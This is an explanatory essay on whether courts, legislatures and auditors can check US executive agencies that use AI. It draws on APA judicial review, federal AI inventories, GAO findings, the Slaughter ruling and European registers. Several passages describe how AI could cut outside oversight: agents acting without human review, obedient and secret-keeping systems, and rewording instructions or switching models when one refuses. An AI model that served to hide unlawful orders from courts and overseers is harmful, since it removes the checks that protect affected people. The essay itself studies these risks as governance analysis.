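# Can Courts and Legislatures Check an Executive Branch That Runs on AI?

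## What courts and legislatures do to check the executive, and where AI enters

The executive is the part of a government that carries out the law. It includes the president or ministers and the departments, agencies and police forces that pay benefits, issue licences, award grants and arrest people. In most democracies other institutions check it. Courts can examine whether an official act was lawful, a process called judicial review. Legislatures write the statutes that the executive must follow and vote the money it spends. Audit offices, which are independent but usually work for the legislature, examine how the executive spent that money and how well its programmes run. In the United States, inspectors general do similar work inside individual agencies.

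These oversight bodies developed when officials made the decisions and recorded their reasons in files. Departments now also use AI to inform, make and carry out decisions, and "executive AI" here refers to all such systems. Whether the old checks still work on executive AI depends on how each check operates, including details such as which documents a judge can read.

### How a court checks the executive

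Courts review executive action only when someone sues, and in the United States the suit usually rests on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 statute that lets people challenge what federal agencies do. *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff, explains the requirements. The plaintiff needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that traces back to the agency's action and that a ruling would probably repair. The action must also be final, so the agency must have finished deciding and legal consequences must follow. And the plaintiff has to challenge a particular act, because the Supreme Court does not let people sue for "wholesale improvement" of a programme. Under that rule, a veteran could more easily challenge the refusal of her own claim than the software that scored every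 claim that year.

If the case clears those hurdles, the judge normally decides it without a trial. Review rests on the administrative record, the documents the agency had before it when it decided, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA)*. The judge asks whether a statute gave the agency the power it used, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges have answered that question without deferring to the agency's own reading of the statute. The judge also asks whether the agency followed the required procedure and whether its decision was "arbitrary and capricious". This last test is mostly about the agency's reasons. The agency must have looked at the relevant data and explained how it got from the facts to its choice, and the court may not uphold the decision for reasons the agency didn't give.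 The judge may not overturn a decision just because they would have preferred a different outcome, and courts sometimes defer heavily to agencies on technical predictions.

Because courts treat the record as complete, plaintiffs in these cases usually get no discovery, the stage of an ordinary lawsuit in which each side can force the other to produce documents and answer questions under oath. Judges occasionally order it, for instance when there are strong signs that the agency left something out or gave a false reason.

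When an agency loses in court, the judge usually sets its decision aside, a remedy called vacatur. *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (Hite, 2025) calls this the "ordinary" remedy under the APA. The judge can instead send the decision back to the agency for a better explanation and leave it in force in the meantime. Injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it, are less common in the environmental cases Hite covers. Before granting one, the judge must weigh the harm, the balance of equities and the public interest. If an agency has unlawfully failed to act, the court can order it to act but cannot dictate the result.

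### How a legislature does it

A legislature can examine a whole programme at once, without waiting for a plaintiff. Its strongest tool is the statute. In December 2022, Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act, which required agencies to keep and publish a list of their AI uses, now known as an AI inventory. Congress can also review agency rules directly under the Congressional Review Act, but only final ones, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defining Final Agency Action for APA and CRA Review* (2023) explains.

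Congress can also refuse funds or attach conditions to them, but it has less control when it appropriates a lump sum. The Supreme Court has ruled that the agency decides how to divide such a sum and that courts will not review its decision. Committees can call officials to public hearings and issue subpoenas, which are orders to appear or hand over documents. An official who refuses may face contempt proceedings, but a criminal contempt case needs a prosecutor from the Justice Department, which is part of the executive. In parliamentary systems, a government falls if it loses the legislature's confidence. A scandal over automated decisions contributed to the fall of a Dutch government, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

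Congress relies on its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), for facts. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) shows how this usually works. Two senators, Gary Peters and Edward Markey, asked how agencies were using generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request. GAO staff chose 12 agencies, checked the AI inventories that 11 of them had filed, and interviewed officials. They found that reported generative uses had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. The work ran from June 2024 to July 2025, and by its end the White House had rescinded and replaced the AI rules in force at the start.

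### What executive AI looks like

The simplest systems sort files. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported that the Administration for Children and Families, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, uses two tools to flag grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. An official can still read every flagged file, but the others may go unread.

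Other systems produce a score that an official relies on. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is developing a program to predict whether a veteran is likely to attempt suicide, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A busy clinician will probably call the veterans with high scores first. A court reviewing why one veteran got no call would then have to examine the score as well as the clinician's decision.

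Some systems make decisions with little or no human involvement, and health insurance is the everyday example. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, write that private insurers use algorithms to review, approve and deny coverage even for people on Medicare, the public scheme for older Americans. The essay does not establish how often a person checks a denial before it goes out. The government's own role grew in December 2025, when the agency that runs Medicare began to reward vendors for using AI to reject requests for care that it considers wasteful.

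Finally, agents carry out a task over many steps. To keep a spare part in stock, for example, an agent can check inventory, compare suppliers and place the order without asking anyone. Konkel (2026) reported in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* that nearly 200 agents were already running autonomously at the agency, which supplies the US armed forces.

### How far it has gone

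The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises the agencies, publishes the best public count of AI uses in the US federal government. Its consolidated inventory, updated on 13 April 2026, lists 3,611 uses. Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Most of the rest are planned, and some have been retired.

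Agencies labelled 445 of the uses high-impact, the government's term for AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The VA (215), Justice (114) and Homeland Security (55) account for 384 of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Which uses get the label depends heavily on how agencies interpret "main basis". FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the government's personnel office told agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category and its extra risk checks.

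The growth rate is less certain than the total. Brookings puts the increase from 2024 at 69%, while Global Government Forum puts it at 105% because it starts from a lower 2024 figure. Part of the increase comes from changes in reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425 mainly because the agency began reporting research projects it had previously left out.

Still, in April 2025 OMB directed agencies to "accelerate the Federal use of AI". The same administration was cutting staff, and Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, links the two, describing a government that is losing experts just as it adopts a powerful substitute for some of their work. How many employees it has lost for good is in dispute. Newhouse (2026), in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*, reported an analysis of how many departing employees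 agencies had replaced, and the personnel office replied that the same data show about 85% were not replaced. Akram (2026), in *The biggest story in the federal workforce cuts isn't how many left*, argues that the loss of expertise matters more than the headcount. Technical staff are one example. Agencies advertised 318 jobs that called for AI skills in 2024, and Brookings counted only 160 full-time ones from the start of 2025 to its report in April 2026. Such staff could explain a system to a judge or an auditor, so the cuts affect oversight as well as the agencies' own work.

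AI has so far done little to replace officials outright. Nearly 60% of the uses with a stage of development listed in the inventory have not got past a pilot. Of the generative uses that GAO examined in 2024, 61% were internal support work such as drafting and summarising. A State Department official estimates that the department's chatbot saves each user about two hours a week, a useful but modest gain. Schneier and Sanders fairly conclude that officials already use AI to govern, but that Americans are not about to be governed fully by it.

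Agencies may not keep a person in the loop for long. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Department of Agriculture, called doing so for AI tasks "untenable" because the resources are gone. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes him as wanting the tools to "do the work, and then report back to us", with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection disagreed at the same event. Neither was announcing policy, but Rojas's argument is about budgets, and it could apply to other agencies that have lost staff.

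### What keeping up requires

To keep up with executive AI, a court or legislature must know that a system was used, obtain the evidence, understand it, act before the harm is done, and be obeyed. If any one of these five conditions fails, the check fails. To take invented numbers, if each condition held four times in five, independently of the others, all five would hold only about one time in three. Real conditions are not independent, since an agency that hides a system will probably also resist handing over the documents, but the check still requires all five.

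Courts and legislatures need to know what an agency did before they can take the other steps. A plaintiff has to trace her injury to the agency's actions, but a refusal letter need not mention that software was used. The AI inventories help, but they leave out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, so their 3,611 entries do not include the supply agents that Konkel described.

Courts and legislatures used to get evidence by asking for an agency's file, but an exchange with a chatbot may never reach that file. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* tells agencies that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt or an answer becomes one depends on how the agency uses it, for example whether it relies on it in a decision or circulates it. Even then it may count as a "transitory" record,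 which staff can destroy once they no longer need it. A judge who reviews only the administrative record could therefore read a memorandum without learning that an AI tool shaped it. In a lawsuit over cancelled humanities grants, the plaintiffs needed discovery to look beyond the official account.

Judges struggled to understand government decisions long before AI. During a 1980s case about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo uses the word scrutability for how easily people who took no part in a government decision can understand it and see who is responsible. An administrator can trace an odd result from an ordinary database query step by step, but Brookings notes that when an AI system flags someone for investigation, the reasoning may be hard to explain or even to reproduce.

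Courts usually review an agency's decision after it is made, partly by design. An agency must finish deciding before anyone can sue, which keeps judges out of unfinished policy. The APA provides no money damages, so a late ruling can cancel a decision without compensating people for harm in the meantime. A preliminary injunction can put the decision on hold during the case, if the plaintiff learns of the decision soon enough to ask for one.

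Courts and legislatures have least control over whether the executive obeys them, because the executive carries out the orders made against it. When a court sends a decision back for better reasons, the agency may supply them and decide the same way again. An agency can also withdraw a challenged policy in the middle of a lawsuit, and some appeals courts will then treat the case as over even though the agency could bring the policy back. This is easy with software, since replacing one version with another may take an afternoon. Auditors have less power than judges because they mostly issue advice. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration called for an AI governance board and a better way of identifying the agency's high-impact uses of AI. GAO and Congress had already criticised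 the agency over AI.

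## The argument that AI strengthens the executive against the other branches

Some American legal scholars expect AI to shift power towards the president even if no statute changes, unless someone acts to restore the balance. They argue that the officials who carry out a president's orders restrain the president from inside, because they sometimes refuse, delay, leak or fear prosecution. AI that takes over their work will by default follow its instructions and report nothing to outsiders. The executive can also put AI to work more easily than Congress or the courts, because it has one head and many more tasks to hand over, so the other branches gain less from the technology.

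Alan Rozenshtein's 2025 lecture at the University of Toledo, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, makes the argument about presidential control. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, covers the rest. The two works are not independent, because Rozenshtein co-wrote the agenda, which repeats his list of mechanisms. Both predict a shift in power without measuring one, so the argument depends on whether each step of the reasoning holds.

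### Officials as a check

In 1952 Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a general about to become president, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and find that nothing happened. "Poor Ike," he said, "it won't be a bit like the Army." Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, thinks Truman was right about the office. One person cannot follow what nearly 3 million employees in some 400 agencies are doing. Staff can stall, misread guidance or never learn what the president wants, and he believes this has limited presidents more than the Constitution has.

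LawAI adds reasons staff might deliberately resist. The law protects employees from punishment if they refuse to break it, and a later administration may prosecute those who comply with illegal orders. Officials also have their own political and moral commitments. Insiders helped expose the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the Pentagon Papers, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Courts and committees often depend on such people to learn what happened.

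The examples also show the limits of this check. People carried out the killings at My Lai and the abuse at Abu Ghraib, and many others knew and kept quiet. The number of scandals that no insider reported is unknown. On this evidence, staff are better at exposing abuses than at preventing them. Officials can also drag out lawful policies simply because they dislike them. LawAI accepts that reasonable people disagree about how much of this resistance is worth keeping.

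### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

Article II of the US Constitution gives "the executive Power" to "a President". Supporters of the unitary executive theory conclude that the president must control everyone who uses that power, chiefly by being able to fire them. For 90 years the main obstacle was *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 ruling that let Congress protect the heads of certain independent agencies from dismissal.

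In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The statute allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He cited none of these reasons and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and won in the lower court. The Supreme Court reversed that result six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that such officers use the president's power, not their own, so they must answer to him, as he answers to the voters.

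The people who might refuse an order or leak it are mostly career staff, not commissioners. The Civil Service Reform Act lets agencies dismiss most of them only for a cause that serves "the efficiency of the service", but it is unclear whether that protection survives *Slaughter*. *Slaughter's Silence* (Bednar 2026) argues that the decision is best read as covering only principal officers, the top officials whom no other officer supervises. The majority said it was not deciding the fate of officials who were not before it. But Roberts wrote that "Subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him", and a border agent could fit that description. He also left out the kind of reassurance about the civil service that he had given in an earlier case. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that some of the language was "exceptionally broad".

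The administration has been testing the limits of its power. It has fired career employees by citing Article II directly, and in June 2026 it ordered agencies to move about 8,000 staff in policy-related jobs into a category without most civil service protections (Wagner, 2026, *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*). Chuzi (2026), in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections*, cites two rulings that reject the idea that the president's removal power overrides civil service law, though he represents fired employees and is not neutral. The case to watch is probably *Jackler*, which concerns two immigration judges whom the Justice Department dismissed without explanation in February 2025. In October 2026, Ricketts (2026), in *Quick Take*, expected a federal appeals court to hear it within two months.

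Staff may not wait for the answer. Bednar cites a recent survey in which only 22.5% of federal employees were confident they could report a suspected violation of the law without retaliation, down from 72% in a 2024 survey. The surveys were not identical, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but job satisfaction also roughly halved. Bednar blames these declines on the administration's treatment of its workforce, not on *Slaughter*, which came later.

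If a president can dismiss anyone who objects, human staff are already a weaker check, so replacing them with AI removes less of a constraint. But dismissal is a clumsy way to control people, because someone has to find out who refused, fire them and recruit a successor, and a fired official can still testify to Congress. A broad reading of *Slaughter* would give the president the legal right to control millions of people but not the practical means, which Rozenshtein claims AI could supply.

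### Rozenshtein's five mechanisms

Four of the mechanisms in Rozenshtein's lecture expand what a president can do. AI-enabled attacks on power grids or banks could give a president a permanent reason to use emergency powers, which courts seldom question. The United States already has more than 40 national emergencies in force.

AI could also remove practical limits on law enforcement. Agencies now choose which violations to pursue because they lack the staff to pursue them all, and Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that they would concentrate on serious cases. Software that identified every visa overstay and started proceedings against each one would make enforcement harsher than Congress intended. Rozenshtein concedes that such software might also be more consistent and accurate than officials.

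His third mechanism is persuasion. The First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech, so a White House could answer a congressional investigation with millions of cheap, personalised messages. The fourth is national security, where secrecy surrounds systems that are already hard to explain.

Fifth, AI could give the president more control over the executive branch itself. Rozenshtein estimates that even a diligent president can attend to only 20 or 30 major issues and must delegate the rest. He imagines "TrumpGPT", a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Every memo and recommendation would pass through it, and it would generate presidential positions on issues the president had never thought about, such as wetland permits or organic food labels. White House staff would periodically show the president a sample of its decisions and correct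 the model.

Rozenshtein's main real-world example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that the administration set up in 2025. In the lecture he describes it using Meta's Llama 2 model to classify employees' replies to a mass email about resigning, and using AI to judge whether their work was essential. But in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, he relied on press reports and said he did not know how far the team had got. Sorting employees' emails also falls far short of predicting what a president wants.

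Goldsmith doubted that a model could predict the president's preferences at all. He cited a second US strike on a boat near Venezuela, which Trump later said he would not have wanted, and asked whether any system trained on Trump's statements would have predicted that. Rozenshtein admitted that this president's preferences are unstable, but replied that AI only has to do better than the existing chain of officials, who also guess. He added that it would matter most in decisions too minor for political appointees to watch. He said that people who study presidential power would consider an executive even 10% stronger "a massively big deal".

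The most convincing version of this argument concerns decisions on individual cases, such as benefits, taxes and immigration, which make up perhaps 99% of what the executive does by volume. If an agency ran every asylum application through a scoring model, the White House could make asylum harder or easier to get nationwide by changing the threshold, without needing a model of the president's mind. Today it would have to persuade or replace the officials who decide the applications.

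LawAI expects such systems to be obedient by default, because their buyers will want obedience, and to keep secrets, because governments will not buy systems that leak them. These traits reflect what governments are likely to order more than any fixed property of AI. A company may restrict what its model will do for a customer, which gives outsiders a possible check that they never had over officials. That check is fragile because, as LawAI worries, governments might try to coerce AI companies into removing safeguards, and because Meta cannot withdraw Llama from an agency that already holds a copy. Some scholars propose "law-following AI" that would refuse unlawful instructions, but its design is unsettled.

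### The same order, given twice

Suppose a benefits agency has 50,000 pending claims, each with a late document. The statute lets officials excuse lateness for a good reason, but the head of the agency orders them to reject every claim. The order may be unlawful, but a competent lawyer could argue either side.

Suppose first that the order goes to 1,000 officials, who have 50 claims each. Before reaching them, it passes through a legal office and several layers of managers, any of whom might object. The work takes a week or two. Some officials ask questions, and some quietly go on excusing late documents. If each official independently has a 1% chance of telling a journalist, an inspector general or a congressional committee, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is still 63%, and at 0.01% it is about 10%. In practice officials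 don't act independently, because one public firing can frighten all of them at once. Even so, it is hard to keep an order secret when so many people receive it.

Having a large number of officials does much less to stop the order. If ten officials refuse, 500 of the 50,000 claimants are spared for the moment, but the head of the agency can then give their files to someone else.

Now the order goes to one model running as 1,000 copies. Perhaps ten people know the instruction, including the head, a lawyer, some managers and the engineers who set the system up. If each has the same 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does falls to just under 10%. The copies share the same training and instruction, so they will mostly behave alike. If the model refuses, the whole order stalls, something ten dissenting officials could never achieve. But the team can reword the instruction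 or switch to another model, and nobody outside the team needs to know. The system could finish the job in an afternoon, before any claimant hears about it.

From then on, AI has some advantages for an overseer. Rejected claimants can sue in both versions. With the officials, a court would have to work out how 1,000 people understood the order, some of whom had discussed it only in a corridor. The model applied a single instruction to every claim. An investigator could run the same files through it again with the dates changed to see whether lateness alone caused the rejections, which nobody can do with officials' past decisions. If a court ruled against the order, one corrected instruction could reopen all 50,000 claims.

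Replacing 1,000 officials with AI makes the abuse less likely to come out early but potentially easier to prove and undo later. That advantage disappears if the agency doesn't keep the instruction, the model version and a log of the model's outputs, and an agency doing something doubtful would have little reason to keep them.

### Whether the executive can use its advantage

LawAI argues that the executive is the easiest branch to equip with AI because it has more tasks to automate and a president can decide to automate them. Congress, by contrast, is "a 'they' not an 'it'", with hundreds of members who often put their party before the institution. LawAI also regards AI as a centralising technology, since one institution can control data centres and models far more easily than it can control many skilled people.

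The record so far is much less impressive. LawAI itself describes government adoption of software as slow and clumsy, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) shows why. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025. The Washington Times (2026) reported that this was up from ten in 2022, but that only 49 were in operation. Staff cuts in 2025 set this work back. The agency's research unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI, its procurement office lost 40% of its staff, and its chief technology officer suspended 10 of 11 projects after half the team left. Fewer tax audits also meant less data to train models on.

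So the administration most eager to control the bureaucracy has damaged its own ability to do so with AI, at least at this agency. Goldsmith also doubted that the government had the competence to build anything like Rozenshtein's system within three to five years. Rozenshtein agreed that it could not build the whole system in that time, but thought that systems for deciding individual cases could come sooner.

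Slow adoption gives overseers little reassurance, however. The IRS did not know whether some of its AI projects were active, paused or cancelled. GAO found the IRS's inventory of AI uses incomplete, and 65 of the 126 uses were exempt from public reporting because they were sensitive or still research. A weak agency may automate less, but it will also have more trouble telling a committee what it has automated.

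### Whether the other branches gain less

Caputo gives the main reason to doubt that courts and legislatures must lose power to the executive. Judges had trouble following what government did long before AI, and he traces this to the 1880s, when Congress began giving technical problems such as railway rates to expert agencies. The law came to require written records, reasons and disclosure, which let judges check an agency's procedure when they could not judge its science. Over time these requirements became an obstacle themselves. The Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to change one number, its limit on fine particles in the air. It processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble, though the law required only a "concise" explanation.

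Caputo calls the resulting dilemma the "capability-accountability trap," in which a government that can solve complex problems becomes too complex to oversee. He reads *Slaughter* as one attempt to escape it. When the president controls an agency, voters at least know whom to blame. But the ruling does not make the agency's reasoning clearer, and in Caputo's view the Court is giving up expertise that the country needs.

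He proposes instead to use AI to make complex decisions easier to understand. It can translate technical material, identify the assumptions a conclusion depends on and search a record that no judge has time to read. Agencies could use it to work through comments and claims, while courts and committees could use it to examine the results. He would require agencies to document and audit their systems, among other new legal duties. He grants that the technology, the politics and the institutions could all fall short.

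The disagreement with LawAI is limited, because its prediction holds only if nobody adopts countermeasures and it also wants AI tools for judges and legislators. The two sides differ more over how much such tools can achieve, which depends on who controls the evidence. If the agency in the thought experiment handed over its instruction and logs, a judge with good software might understand the policy faster than any judge could have understood 1,000 officials. If the agency left the instruction out, the software would only help the judge read an incomplete file more quickly. AI might also make responsibility less clear. LawAI warns that a government system can act online without identifying itself as one, and knowing that the president is in charge of every agency doesn't help a victim who can't tell that an agency was involved.

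### Whether closer control is democratic

Many people would welcome a president who could make the bureaucracy do as he asks. The whole country elects him but not his staff, a point Roberts relied on in *Slaughter*. He quoted James Madison's "chain of dependence", in which the lowest officials depend on the president and the president on the community. Rozenshtein acknowledges that a model applying one elected person's preferences to millions of decisions would fulfil this idea, though he considers the result absurd. When Rozenshtein compared it to dictatorship, Goldsmith asked why the comparison holds if voters choose the president and the law constrains the AI.

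Rozenshtein answered that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably follow the law, and suggested imagining the same power in the hands of the other party's president. He also thinks a balance between the president, Congress and the civil service may reflect the public's will better than one person's choices. He admitted that at this point the debate about AI turns into a debate about democracy. Bednar, who does research with him, adds that presidents' success depends more on a capable workforce than on a tightly controlled one. Justice Sonia Sotomayor raised a different fear in her *Slaughter* dissent, writing that the majority had turned the president's duty to execute the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

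Even if the democratic defence succeeds, it justifies the president's control over his subordinates, not his freedom from the courts. The Supreme Court acknowledged in *Slaughter* that the president is not all-powerful and cited *United States v. Nixon*, the 1974 case in which it ordered Richard Nixon to hand over recordings of his conversations. Prosecutors knew to ask for the tapes because a former White House aide, Alexander Butterfield, had told a Senate committee about the recording system.

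## Finding out that a system was used

A claimant who doesn't know that software scored her file will not ask a court to examine the score. An auditor can't select a system that nobody has mentioned, and a committee can't call its manager to a hearing. A claimant who finds out late also has less time to act, because deadlines usually run from the decision or the letter announcing it. Someone who is refused a US Social Security disability benefit has 60 days to appeal, whether or not she suspects that software was involved.

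Governments disclose their use of AI in three main ways. They publish lists of systems, which mostly help journalists, researchers and oversight bodies. They sometimes tell a person that they used AI in a decision about her. They also answer freedom of information requests, but the requester has to know what to ask for.

### What US agencies must publish

The Advancing American AI Act leaves the details of the AI inventories to OMB. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, directs agencies to update the inventory at least once a year. The entries follow a template in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). An agency may have to state what problem the AI is meant to solve, what it produces, who supplied it, what data went into it and whether it uses demographic variables. For a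 high-impact use already in operation, the agency must also state whether it tested the system beforehand, whether anyone reviewed it independently and whether people can appeal.

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not file AI inventories at all. Civilian agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system, and most research unless the AI already influences decisions about individuals. M-25-21 also doesn't count software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote, so an agency could reject thousands of claims with a hand-written formula without having to list it.

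Agencies then prepare a second, public version. They may remove anything that freedom of information law lets them withhold, but OMB forbids them to remove a use in order to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or embarrassment. Outsiders can't tell whether an agency has followed that rule, since they see only the public version. OMB receives the full list, but it is also part of the executive branch. For a time, outsiders also could not check what agencies were supposed to report. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* noted that OMB, unlike in earlier years, had not put its 2025 guidance online, and that reporters had obtained a copy.

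The legal basis is also temporary. The Act requires inventories only through 2027, according to GAO's May 2026 report *AI in Small Business Contracting*. OMB's requirement, in memo M-25-21, has no end date, but a later administration could replace that memo as easily as the current one replaced the memo before it.

### How complete the US inventories are

In December 2023 GAO reviewed the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies. Three had reported no AI, and the other 20 had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 gave full information about every use. The rest left out required details, such as whether a system was in operation yet, or made mistakes. Two listed software that they later decided wasn't AI. GAO made 35 recommendations, 15 of them to correct AI inventories. In September 2025 GAO reported that agencies had carried out four of the 35 by July, none of which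 concerned an AI inventory.

The Small Business Administration, which helps small firms obtain loans and government contracts, published no inventory of its AI uses for any year from 2021 to 2024. It had used machine learning since 2021 to look for fraud in its pandemic loan programmes, yet officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) they had believed until 2023 that they had nothing to report. They had not asked anyone outside the chief information officer's department. In 2024 the agency drew up an internal list of 21 uses and promised on its website to publish an inventory by December. It did not publish one, and officials could not explain why, because nobody had documented the decisions and the responsible staff had left.

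ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that Senator Joni Ernst wrote to the agency in 2024 to ask why it had not reported uses that it had acknowledged in public. She could ask because the agency had talked about the fraud tool elsewhere. When the agency finally published an inventory in March 2026, it listed seven projects from 2025, all at an early stage. The agency had dropped the fraud tool by then, so a borrower whose loan the tool had flagged would not find it listed.

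This looks more like neglect than concealment, but borrowers are no better informed either way. The agency agreed to write procedures and assign responsibility for the inventory. The same month GAO issued its report, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would require the agency to report to Congress on its AI every year, according to FedScoop.

IRS officials told GAO that the agency had contracted for several AI tools to help build criminal cases, and that none of them appeared in its inventory, even the internal version. GAO recommended that the IRS identify all its existing contracts that involve AI, which suggests that the IRS didn't know everything it had bought. Commercial software increasingly comes with AI features, so other agencies probably have the same problem.

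Agencies may disclose little about the systems they do report. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the required details about managing risk. Agencies had also stopped classifying 32 uses as high-impact that carried the equivalent label in 2024. Nine of these were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. The 32 also included software that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. In over half of the 32 cases, agencies said the AI was not the main basis for a decision. FedScoop counted 110 further uses that agencies decided were not high-impact, although OMB presumes that uses in those categories are. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that whether AI is the main basis "can be really hard to tell". She thinks it is much easier to ask whether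 AI is part of the decision process at all.

Brookings also notes that the inventories leave out AI that DOGE deployed, so the total of 3,611 uses is a minimum and may omit some of the uses that an overseer would most want to examine. Still, agencies do list contentious systems, such as the grant-screening tools at the Administration for Children and Families. Anyone who lost a grant there now has a reason to ask whether software flagged it.

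### Registers in Europe

The Netherlands opened a public algorithm register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. It covers simple rule-based programs as well as machine learning, so it is broader than the US inventory. But no statute required agencies to use it when it opened, and many didn't. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked central government bodies what AI they had. They named 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the register. Some were still experiments, which explains part of the gap but seems unlikely to explain most of it.

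The United Kingdom has the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for explaining what a tool does, why a public body uses it and who is responsible for it. The government published the first version in 2021 and announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use it. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The requirement is government policy, so a department that ignores it breaks no law. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records had been published by January 2025. Departments have added more since.

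The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, instead requires public authorities to register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database before they start using them. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets public benefits. Most entries will be public, but those on policing, migration and border control go into a closed section that only the European Commission and national regulators can read. People affected by the systems in the closed section, who have the most to lose from a mistake, will therefore learn the least from the database.

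The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. With either start date, the database is too new to judge by its contents.

The US inventory has produced far more entries than the early Dutch and British registers, even allowing for the size of the federal government, most likely because Congress requires it and OMB collects the entries by a fixed date in a fixed format. Even with that requirement, one agency missed four years in a row.

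### Telling the person affected

Even a complete register would not tell a claimant whether one of the listed systems was used on her claim. She would need notice, and US federal law contains no general duty to give it. When an agency denies a written application, the APA requires it to state its grounds briefly. The agency can meet that requirement by writing "Your income exceeds the limit," even if a program misread her payslip.

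M-25-21 sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. One gives affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", but none requires an agency to tell them that it used AI. The memorandum mentions such notice only for pilots. An agency that wants to exempt a pilot from the minimum practices should, where possible, tell people in advance so that they can opt in or out. People may therefore learn about a pilot but not about the finished system. OMB also states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant could not sue to enforce it.

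The Biden administration's March 2024 OMB memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, went further than the current rules. It required agencies to notify people when AI led to a decision against them, such as the refusal of a benefit. M-25-21 replaced it about a year later. A claimant can still appeal, but an appeal is less useful if she doesn't know that the error may be in an AI system's score.

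There are reasonable objections to notifying people of every use of AI at every stage. If officials use AI for some part of almost every letter, readers would learn nothing from a standard line saying so and would soon ignore it, as they ignore cookie banners. A warning that software has flagged someone for fraud could also help a real fraudster destroy evidence. These objections are much weaker against telling someone, in the letter that refuses her claim, that an AI score or recommendation counted against her.

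EU law comes closer to this. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, an organisation must tell people when it makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means and give them meaningful information about the logic. An agency could once avoid this duty fairly easily by having an official approve the result. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

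The AI Act goes further again. Organisations must tell people when they use most kinds of high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. An official's involvement no longer removes this duty. Police have narrower obligations, and the general duty has the same disputed start date as the database. The Act also creates a right to an explanation, which matters most once a case reaches a judge.

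### Asking for information, and the BOSCO case

Freedom of information laws let anyone request government documents, even if they haven't been harmed. But the US Freedom of Information Act covers only existing records, and the requester must describe them well enough for staff to find them. An agency doesn't have to answer a question such as "Did AI help decide my claim?" A request for a named program's contract, test results or manual is much more likely to succeed.

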